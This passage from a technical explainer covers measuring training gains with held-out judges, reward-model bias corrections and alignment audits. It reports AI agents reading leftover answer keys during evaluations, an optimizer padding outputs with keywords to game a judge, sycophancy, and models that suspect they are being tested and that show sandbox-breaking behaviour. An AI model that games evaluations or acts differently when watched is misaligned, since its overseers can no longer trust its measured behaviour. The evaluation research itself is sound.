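The correction made no practical difference across all competitors and only a small difference against the strongest. On single translations, the corrected metric was slightly better than COMET among strong systems (0.455 compared with 0.446) but no better overall. Correcting the compromised metric still worked better than switching to another neural metric.

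Accuracy over all competitors rose to 0.866 when the correction used only reference-based metrics as inputs and all the other systems as training examples, but fell to 0.607 when it used only lexical metrics and the original training system. The researchers compared these versions on the same test data, so the best figure is probably somewhat optimistic. A correction that varies this much with its inputs is hard to trust without human grades to check it against.

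MINTADJUST removes only the inflation that the other metrics don't share, so a bias common to all of them remains in the adjusted score. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that these metrics are also distorted, though less than COMET, and hope that using a varied set dilutes the distortion. Chat models pose a further problem because the regression is a random forest, which can't extrapolate. If it was fitted to an untrained model's short answers, it has no basis for correcting scores on much longer ones.

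### Rewriting both answers into one style

A developer can remove the features that might distort the score instead of correcting the score itself. The unrelated model that paraphrases both answers in the check for preference leakage can also put them into the same plain format and make them similar in length. This takes two extra generations per comparison and removes most of the effect of lists, bold text and tone.

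Rewriting answers in plain prose doesn't remove the evaluator's preferences about content. A flattering answer may still agree with the user's mistake, and an invented statistic will still be there. Length is hard to match fairly, because shortening an answer removes content and lengthening it encourages the rewriter to add some.

The rewriter may also hide a real improvement. A base model's answers often digress, and a helpful rewriter will cut the digressions and perhaps correct errors, which makes the base model look better than it is. Measuring accuracy on questions with known answers, before and after rewriting, can reveal this. If the base model's accuracy rises, the rewriter is repairing its answers and the comparison understates the gain from training. A drop in the trained model's accuracy means the rewriter is damaging good answers.

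### Blind expert raters

Human raters are not automatically held out. In the invented example, the reward model gives length a weight of 0.5 and sycophancy a weight of 0.3. If it learned these weights accurately from its annotators, and the developer asked the same kind of people to evaluate the trained model, they would report a gain of 1.34. The true gain is 1.00, and the biased judge reports 1.29. Recruiting new raters, as Ouyang and colleagues did, would not change this if both groups had the same preferences.

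As in translation, the experts should check individual claims against a source before they choose an answer. The developer should hide which model wrote each answer and randomize the order. Blinding is never complete in a comparison with a base model, because the experts can often recognize the base model's answers by their rambling.

Expert time is expensive. If three experts each spend ten minutes per comparison on 400 comparisons, the evaluation takes 200 hours. Noisy votes can also make the gain look smaller than it is. Suppose the experts effectively choose at random on a fifth of the prompts, and the trained model wins 60% of all comparisons. It must then have won 62.5% on the remaining prompts. Having several experts vote on the same pairs shows how often they disagree, and a report should include that rate.

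To check whether the experts share a bias with the annotators, the developer can select the pairs in which both answers have the same number of errors and cover the same points. If the experts consistently choose the longer answer in those pairs, they may have the same preference as the reward model, unless the extra length helps readers in some other way.

### Known facts and outcomes

The most independent evaluator checks the result and ignores the answer's wording. A program can compare a number with the correct one, run code against tests, or check whether an assistant that claims to have booked a flight has changed the booking database. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that such checks are often expensive, slow or unavailable. In a live system, checking whether an assistant can issue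 a refund might require issuing a real one.

Known outcomes can also be used to measure how often a judge passes failed attempts. Quinn and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter judge read records of an assistant's work on customer-service tasks and decide whether it had succeeded. The judge passed 17.3% of the failed attempts with general instructions and 11.5% with instructions developed from examples whose outcomes were known. These percentages imply 9 and 6 of 52 failed attempts, a difference of only three that could easily be chance. The two versions also did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with the true outcome.

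A developer comparing a base model with its trained version can calculate the judge's *false-pass rate*, the share of failures that the judge passes, separately for each model. If the judge passes 5% of the base model's failures and 17% of the trained model's, training has made failures more convincing to the judge. A single rate for both models would hide this change.

A check on outcomes doesn't measure other qualities, such as whether an explanation is clear. It can also fail if the policy gets access to the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early test runs in which agents had access to files left over from previous evaluations, and some read the answer key. Unexpectedly high scores on the hardest questions are one sign of this, but rerunning the test with new questions in an isolated environment is a better way to detect it.

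### A comparison with four evaluators

Suppose a developer has post-trained a base model and compares the two models' answers to 400 prompts, giving the base model a few example exchanges to help it answer. The first judge comes from the reward model's lineage, and the second is unrelated to the reward model as far as anyone knows. The second judge then repeats the comparison with both answers put in the same style. Finally, experts compare the original answers without knowing which model wrote each. All the figures are invented.

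| Evaluator | Trained model's win rate | 95% interval | Share of gain, points | Share of gain, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related judge | 80% | 76–84% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated judge | 70% | 66–74% | 67% | 61% |
| Unrelated judge, matched style | 64% | 59–69% | 47% | 42% |
| Blind experts | 60% | 55–65% | 33% | 29% |

The *surviving share* is the part of the related judge's measured gain that another evaluator also finds. In percentage points, the related judge puts the trained model 30 points above an even result and the experts put it 10 points above, so the share is

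$$\frac{60-50}{80-50} = 33\%$$

The same calculation in log-odds gives

$$\frac{\log(0.60/0.40)}{\log(0.80/0.20)} = \frac{0.41}{1.39} = 29\%$$

Percentage points are easier to explain, but near 100% even a large improvement adds few of them. Log-odds match the Bradley-Terry model, in which a fixed advantage in score adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. The two figures are close here. They would differ more if the related judge's win rate were 95%, and a report should then give both.

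The surviving share is quite uncertain, ranging from roughly 17% to 50% in points and 14% to 45% in log-odds if we treat the sampling errors in the two win rates as independent. Because both evaluators saw the same prompts, resampling whole prompts would give a more accurate and usually slightly narrower interval. With 100 expert comparisons, the interval for the experts' win rate alone would be about 50% to 70%, barely enough to show that the trained model was better at all.

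The individual drops are even less certain. The 10-point drop from the related to the unrelated judge has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is probably not chance. The next two drops, 6 points after matching the style and 4 points after switching to experts, are within their margins and could be chance. The developer can conclude that the measured gain was larger with the related judge than with the others, but not how much of the difference was due to style.

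A surviving share of 33% also doesn't mean that exactly two-thirds of the gain was bias. Noise in the experts' judgments would lower the share, and any preferences they have in common with the reward model would raise it. If those preferences favor behavior the developer doesn't want, part of the surviving third is also bias.

Now suppose the unrelated judge had also given a win rate of 80%. Better answers might account for the whole log-odds advantage of 1.39, or for only 0.41, with the other 0.98 coming from a bias both judges share. Both explanations predict the same two win rates, so the judges' agreement doesn't favour either. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that at least one judge is wrong, that one is noisier, or that they weight qualities differently. To tell the two explanations apart, the developer needs an evaluator that would respond differently to the suspected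 bias, such as experts or a check on facts.

### Best-of-n as a control

Without any training, the developer can also test whether the reward model inflates the related judge's scores. For each prompt, the base model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Both evaluators then compare that answer with a randomly chosen answer from the same model. Selection can change the base model's distribution only slightly, because the KL divergence for best-of-$n$ is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.84 for 16 answers.

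Suppose the selected answers win 66% of comparisons according to the related judge but only 53% according to the experts. These win rates are 16 and 3 points above 50%, so the surviving share is 3/16, or 19%. With 400 prompts, the experts' result is compatible with no improvement. Since the base model's weights never changed, the inflation must come from an overlap between what the reward model selects and what the judge overrates. If the win rates had instead been 60% according to the judge and 58% according to the experts, the reward model would be selecting better answers. A large inflation in the trained model would then more likely have come from instruction tuning or from optimizing too far.

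Unlike in a placebo test, the true gain here should not be zero, because a good reward model will pick better answers. The control can also miss a bias. If the base model almost never writes lists, the reward model can rarely select them, however much it favours them. Repeating the test with the instruction-tuned model that preference training started from would help, and would also separate the effects of instruction tuning and the reward model.

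A weak result may have a duller explanation, which is that the scorer can't tell the candidates apart. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a selector on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, which many developers would find acceptable. But the answers it selected achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over random choice:

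$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of selected answers} - \text{quality of random answers}}{\text{quality of best answers} - \text{quality of random answers}}$$

Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. GPT-5's scores often distinguished prompts with worse answers from prompts with better ones, which doesn't help to choose among answers to the same prompt. The correlation within prompts was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of similar answers tied.

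Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly raised recovery from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs, though 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer that was easy to reject. This result also matters for choosing an evaluator, because comparing a base model with a trained one depends on judging answers to the same prompt. A developer who validates a judge against experts should therefore report their agreement on such answers.

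### Judges in published alignment audits

Developers also have to choose a judge when they test whether a model behaves safely. Anthropic has built automated auditing agents for these tests and used them for the system cards (published test reports) of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One language model, the auditor, puts the tested model in simulated situations, and a judge scores the conversation. Anthropic also released an open-source tool called Petri, which it first applied to 14 leading models.

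*Petri*, a page in an independent summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes the choice of judges for a test with Petri 2.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 acted as auditors in 362 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored every conversation, and their scores were averaged. The judges came from three developers, and naming them disclosed that one, Claude Opus 4.6, had the same developer as the tested model. The names don't establish whether Opus 4.6 or a related model also supplied any of the training signal.

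Averaging scores across judges reduces the effect of one judge's leniency towards related models but does not remove it. If Claude Opus 4.6 scored Claude models 0.3 points too favourably and the other two judges were fair, the average would still be 0.1 points too favourable. Reporting each judge's scores separately would let readers see such a difference, but not a leniency that all three judges shared.

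According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another page of the same summary, Anthropic's own, larger audit ran 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and used a judge model separate from the investigator to score them. Calling the judge separate doesn't establish that it is independent, because it could still be a closely related model. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic called the model its most aligned to date on this audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The judge's biases may partly cancel in this comparison because all four are post-trained Claude models, but only if training moved them equally far toward what the judge favours.

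Outside testers make the evaluation more independent. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR as outside testers of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. But both models expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A different judge can't correct for this, because even an unbiased judge can score only the model's behaviour during the test.

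### What to disclose

A reader who wants to know how much of a gain to believe needs more than the final win rate. A report should disclose:

- the exact version and known lineage of every reward model and judge, with unknown entries marked as unknown
- the full grading instructions, and whether training used the same ones
- the results from every evaluator, including those that found no gain, and separate results for each member of a panel
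- the number of prompts, the share of ties and the sampling error, with prompts as the unit
- average length and formatting before and after training
- how the developer recruited and blinded the human raters, how often they agreed, and whether similar people had labelled the training data
- the best-of-n control, scored by the same evaluators
- how often the developers consulted each evaluator during development, and what they decided on that basis

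The last item matters because an evaluator can influence a model without supplying any reward. A developer who tries 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest win rate is doing best-of-n selection among whole models. Suppose all 20 are equally good and each win rate has an independent standard error of 2 points. The highest will be almost 4 points too high on average. Retesting the chosen version on fresh prompts would remove this part of the inflation, but not the part due to the evaluator's biases. If some versions write longer responses and the judge scores longer responses higher, the developer will tend to keep one of those versions, and the same judge will overrate it on new prompts too.

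*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic search in which an optimizer rewrote a prompt to raise a judge's scores for the resulting explanations. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the optimizer made every explanation begin with a stock paragraph full of them. The scores rose although the added text meant nothing.

Tuning the judge can cause the same kind of problem. The developers in that study adjusted a judge's instructions on 15 sets of examples until it matched human labels 80% of the time. With the same instructions, the judge matched only 51.9% of the time on the full collection of 54 sets. The 15 sets could no longer show how accurate the judge was because they had been used to tune it.

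A developer needs at least two evaluators, one to guide daily decisions and one for the final result. The developer should choose the second one's prompts, instructions and method of analysis before training begins, and run it only after selecting the final model. If the developer changes the model in response to a disappointing result, that evaluator has become part of development, and the developer needs a new one for the next final result.

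## Correcting a bias and checking that it has not moved

A developer who knows that a reward model favours long answers can try to remove that preference before training a policy. The main ways are to retrain the reward model on new pairs, edit its internal representation, subtract a length penalty, or recalibrate the scores. Each can reduce a bias on the audit set, but the trained policy may still behave worse because correcting one feature can shift optimization to another.

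### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual retraining adds training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had the feature, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. The chosen answer was unchanged and still preferred. For example, if the rewrite adds medical jargon to a rejected answer about blood pressure, the reward model can fit the new pair better by scoring jargon lower.

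The researchers made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature and fine-tuned the four reward models on them. For structure and jargon they mixed in 250 examples from Chatbot Arena, so that the training data stayed closer to real conversations. Averaged over the five features, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the reward models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The averages hide large differences between features:

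| Feature | Change in skew, points (95% interval) | Change in miscalibration, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

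Only the biases towards vagueness and jargon clearly improved on both measures. The reward models chose the longer version less often, but there is little sign that they had learned when people want it. They had favoured structure and sycophancy no more often than people did, so there was no excess to remove. Because the new pairs always mark the feature as worse, retraining probably made the reward models favour these two features less often than people do. A developer should therefore check that a scorer favours a feature more often than people do before correcting it.

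Correcting length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each, also worked. The skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% for length, from 47.5% to just over 23% for jargon, and from about 61% to 38.5% for vagueness. The RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

The test has two weaknesses. The same rewriting prompts produced both the training pairs and the audit pairs, so the improvement may be smaller on naturally long or vague answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues also did not train a policy against the corrected reward models.

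### Removing a direction from the representation

Fein and colleagues edited reward models without retraining them. They worked on the *hidden state* $h$, the long list of numbers that a reward model's last layer turns into a score. The researchers collected hidden states for verbose correct answers and for concise correct answers to the same mathematics questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity. They then removed that direction from every hidden state:

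$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}} \rVert}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, nothing of the direction remains. If the last layer is linear, so that $r = u^\top h$, the corrected score is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(u^\top p)(p^\top h)$$

The method works like a length penalty, but it uses the reward model's own representation of verbosity and takes the size of the penalty from the model's weights. When $u^\top p$ is negative, the reward model penalizes verbosity, and the correction restores the points that verbose responses lost.

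Removing the direction narrowed the score gap between concise and padded correct answers, both for the older reward model, which scored padded answers higher, and for the newer ones, which scored them lower. It did not lower accuracy on the concise answers.

Correcting for a second direction, which represents hedging, made the reward models more willing to accept a correct answer that began with an expression of doubt. The corrected models still preferred the direct version on questions they ranked correctly, and preferred the hedged version on questions they got wrong. The method did not work well on sycophancy or the preference for particular models' styles. Fein and colleagues suggest that these biases depend too much on context for a single direction to capture.

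### Adjusting the score

A length penalty leaves the reward model alone and subtracts a fixed amount per token from its score:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

Here $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\lambda$ is the penalty per 100 tokens. The developer has to choose $\lambda$, and the formula does not relate it to how much the reward model overrates length.

Calibration estimates the adjustment from data. Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a smooth curve of score against length over many answers and subtract the curve from each score. If 200-token answers average 3 points and 400-token answers average 4, a 400-token answer loses one point more than a 200-token answer. The curve can bend, so the method can handle a reward model whose scores rise with length only up to a point. But if longer answers also score higher because they are better, calibration subtracts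 points they earned for quality.

### A length penalty that made answers overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues tested how a length penalty affects a trained policy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with a penalty of $\lambda = 0$, 4 or 8 and four random seeds for each value. The runs with $\lambda = 0$ are the control.

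As the penalty rose to its highest value, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness. The probability that a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the control runs, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the starting model, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning itself.

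Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the correction a success.

The proposed mechanism is that hedges add words and reward models already tend to score them down, so a length penalty adds to the pressure on the policy to drop them. The researchers call the general effect *reward bias substitution*, in which correcting one feature moves optimization onto a correlated one.

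The mechanism probably doesn't explain the whole result. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and some of the drop in accuracy may come directly from answers being too short. The reward model also may not have had the bias that the penalty was meant to correct, since it is one of the recent models that did worse in tests by Fein and colleagues when correct mathematics answers were padded. The experiment covers only one policy model and one reward model.

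Other features, such as sycophancy, may also be tied to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour answers that side with the user. However, the researchers found no significant change in sycophancy in the GRPO runs.

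### Why a fixed audit set is not enough

To say when a correction has worked, Lamparth and colleagues compare two optimal policies. Let $\pi$ be the optimum for the original reward $r$ and $\pi'$ the optimum for the corrected reward $r'$, with the same starting model and the same $\beta$. Let $R$ be the true reward and $\phi_j$ a feature. Then

$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R], \qquad \Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j]$$

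A feature is *spurious* if it doesn't affect the true reward once the other features are fixed. The outcome depends on whether true reward rises and on whether any spurious feature other than the corrected one changes:

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | At least one changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | successful correction | contaminated success |
| Stays the same | no effect | neutral substitution |
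| Falls | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

Their first theorem is that no score computed on a fixed audit set can reliably distinguish these outcomes. This holds for ranking accuracy, calibration, the correlation between reward and length, and any combination of such measures, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

In symbols, let $\mu$ be the distribution of prompts and answers in the audit set and $\Phi$ the list of features. For every $\beta > 0$ there are four starting policies, with $\mu$, $r$, $r'$, $R$ and $\Phi$ all held fixed, such that every audit score

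$$B\big(\text{joint distribution of } (r, r', R, \Phi) \text{ under } \mu\big)$$

is the same in all four cases, while the outcomes are successful correction, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection.

The proof works because the audit set carries no information about the starting policy, on which the result of training depends. Take three features: length $\phi_1$, confidence $\phi_2$ and quality $\phi_3$. The reward model scores $r = \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \phi_3$, the true reward is $R = \phi_3$, and the correction removes length, leaving $r' = \phi_2 + \phi_3$. In the audit set the features are independent. In the starting model's answers they have unit variance and covariance matrix $S$. By the linear-Gaussian formula, the correction changes the policy's average confidence by $-S_{12}/\beta$ and its average quality by $-S_{13}/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, four starting models give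 four outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection |

The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between the first two features, so the second one falls after the correction. The definition counts a change in either direction, so "substitution" also covers cases in which the other bias shrinks. The negative correlation used here fits the GRPO experiment better, because shorter answers were more confident in that experiment.

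The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also applies only when the audit answers are distributed differently from the starting model's answers. If the audit set consists of the starting model's own answers and $\beta$ is known, the developer can estimate both changes without training by weighting the answers once by $e^{r/\beta}$ and once by $e^{r'/\beta}$, with the weights normalized for each prompt. This estimate is poor when the optimized policy favours answers that the starting model rarely gives. Standard reward-model benchmarks use answers from other sources, so the theorem applies to them. Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

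Corrections usually also change the scale of the reward, which affects training. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$. In the example above, the standard deviation of the reward on the audit set falls from $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ to $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Part of any difference between the two policies may therefore come from weaker optimization rather than from removing the length bias.

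The choice of audit set can even reverse the direction of a correction. In one of the researchers' simulations, the reward included a squared term for length, so the estimated weight on length depended on how long the audit answers were. The estimate was +1.0 when the answers matched the starting model's average length and −1.4 when they were 1.5 standard deviations shorter. Correcting with the +1.0 estimate led to harmful substitution. With the −1.4 estimate, the correction added reward for length and led to a contaminated success.

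### Measuring the optimized policies

The second theorem is the positive counterpart. If the developer measures the true reward and every other spurious feature on answers from both optimized policies, those measurements identify the outcome. In symbols, when the correction targets feature $i$, the sign of $\Delta J$ together with

$$\mathbb{1}\big[\Delta_j \neq 0 \text{ for some spurious } \phi_j,\; j \neq i\big]$$

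determines the cell of the outcome table. The proof is short, because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by these same quantities. The same classification carries over to DPO, with the reward implied by the policy's probabilities in place of the reward model's score.

The technical assumptions are that rewards and features are bounded, that no feature duplicates a combination of the others, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Real text only roughly satisfies the last one, since a five-word answer can't contain twenty exclamation marks.

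A more practical assumption is that someone has listed the features to watch. If the researchers had tracked length and sycophancy but not confidence, they would have classified their own GRPO result as overcorrection and might have tried a smaller penalty. A clean result means only that none of the listed features moved on average. If half the answers became more confident and half less, average confidence could stay the same.

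When the reward model and the judge share a bias, the true reward is the hardest requirement to meet. If the developer substitutes a judge's score, and the judge also gives higher scores to confident answers, $\Delta J$ can be positive even though the answers have become worse. This problem did not arise with TriviaQA because its questions have known answers. For tasks without known answers, the developer needs a held-out evaluator, and the theorem does not help in choosing one.

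### Thirty published corrections and two re-tests

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to establish a successful correction. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the researchers' own re-tests. Another twelve measured a gain on the trained or selected answers but did not report what happened to a stated list of other features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on a policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured confidence on the policy's answers.

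The survey shows how little most evaluations check, but it is not evidence that most corrections fail. Some of the twelve measured gains may well come from corrections that worked without moving the bias elsewhere.

The researchers re-tested the calibration by Huang and colleagues and the removal of a linear direction by Fein and colleagues, a method Lamparth had helped develop. They applied both to five reward models and used the corrected scores for best-of-n selection.

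On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all answers were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four recent reward models had a negative correlation after calibration, and for three of them it was stronger than before. On GSM8K math problems, all five reward models had a positive correlation after calibration, and for the four recent ones it was stronger than before.

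A correlation pooled across questions can be zero even when a length bias remains within each question. In an invented example, an easy question has answers of 100 and 200 words with corrected scores of 2 and 1, and a hard question has answers of 300 and 400 words with scores of 2.5 and 1.5. The correlation between length and score over all four answers is zero, but best-of-n compares only answers to the same question, so it picks the shorter one both times. Lamparth and colleagues recommend subtracting each prompt's averages before estimating the bias.

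Compared with no correction, calibration raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval in two cases and lowered it in two others. On GSM8K, it lowered the accuracy of the selected answers by 3.6 points in one case. Removing the linear direction did better, raising true reward for four of the five reward models. For two combinations of method, reward model and benchmark, the loss was larger than sampling noise, although the correction had appeared successful when measured by the pooled correlation.

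### What a correction does to a shared bias

Removing the effect of length from the reward model or the judge may not reduce the bias they share. The result depends on how length varies with the other features that the judge overrates.

Suppose longer answers from the starting model tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, and quality is unrelated to both. The reward model gives quality, length and confidence weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.3, and the judge gives them 1, 0.1 and 0.4. All the weights are invented, and $\beta = 1$. The table shows the effect of setting the weight on length to zero in one scorer or in both:

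| Length removed from | Change in length | Change in confidence | True gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | +0.35 | +0.05 | 1.00 | 1.055 |
| judge only | +0.35 | +0.05 | 1.00 | 1.020 |
| reward model only | −0.15 | +0.30 | 1.00 | 1.105 |
| both | −0.15 | +0.30 | 1.00 | 1.120 |

Before the correction, the reward for length limited confidence. Once the reward model stops rewarding length, confidence rises and the judge rewards it, so the inflation grows from 0.055 to 0.105. Correcting the judge too increases the inflation further, because the judge no longer penalizes the shorter answers. The developer would see shorter answers and a higher score from a judge without length bias, and would have good reason to think that both corrections had worked.

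Other numbers give the opposite result. If length and confidence were uncorrelated, removing length from the reward model would reduce the inflation from 0.17 to 0.12. In general, removing a weight of $w_l$ on length from the reward model changes the inflation by

$$-\frac{w_l\,(v_l + \rho\, v_c)}{\beta}$$

where $v_l$ and $v_c$ are the judge's weights on length and confidence and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two features. With a positive $w_l$, the inflation rises whenever $v_l + \rho v_c$ is negative.

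The correction method can also create new shared biases. If a developer retrains the reward model and the judge on the same counterfactual pairs, both learn from one model's examples of padded or vague answers and may miss the same kinds of padding.

### Checks after a correction

Several of these checks come from Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations. The others follow from the problems above.

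1. Run best-of-n or a short training run with the original reward and with the corrected one, from the same starting model and on the same prompts.
2. Measure length, stated confidence and sycophancy on both sets of answers, along with any other feature that the reward model or judge is known to favour. Write the list before looking at the results.
3. Score both sets with a held-out evaluator, and include open-ended questions with known answers. Multiple-choice accuracy alone would have missed the damage in the GRPO experiment.
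4. Calculate the correlation between the reward and the corrected feature among answers to the same prompt, not only over all answers.
5. Compare the spread of the reward before and after the correction. If it has changed, rescale the corrected reward or adjust $\beta$, and repeat the comparison.
6. Try weaker versions of the correction. If a partial correction raises true reward and the full one lowers it, the full one was too strong. If every version lowers it, the feature probably carried real information about quality.
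7. Repeat the test with a starting model of a different lineage, since the same correction can succeed with one and fail with another.
8. Recalculate how far the errors of the reward model and the judge overlap, using answers from the newly trained policy.

Small changes will appear by chance, so the developer needs a threshold, such as 1.96 standard errors for a 95% interval. With ten independent features and no real change, at least one would cross that threshold about 40% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues accept such false alarms to miss fewer real shifts. Before abandoning the correction, a developer can use new prompts to retest any feature that crosses the threshold.
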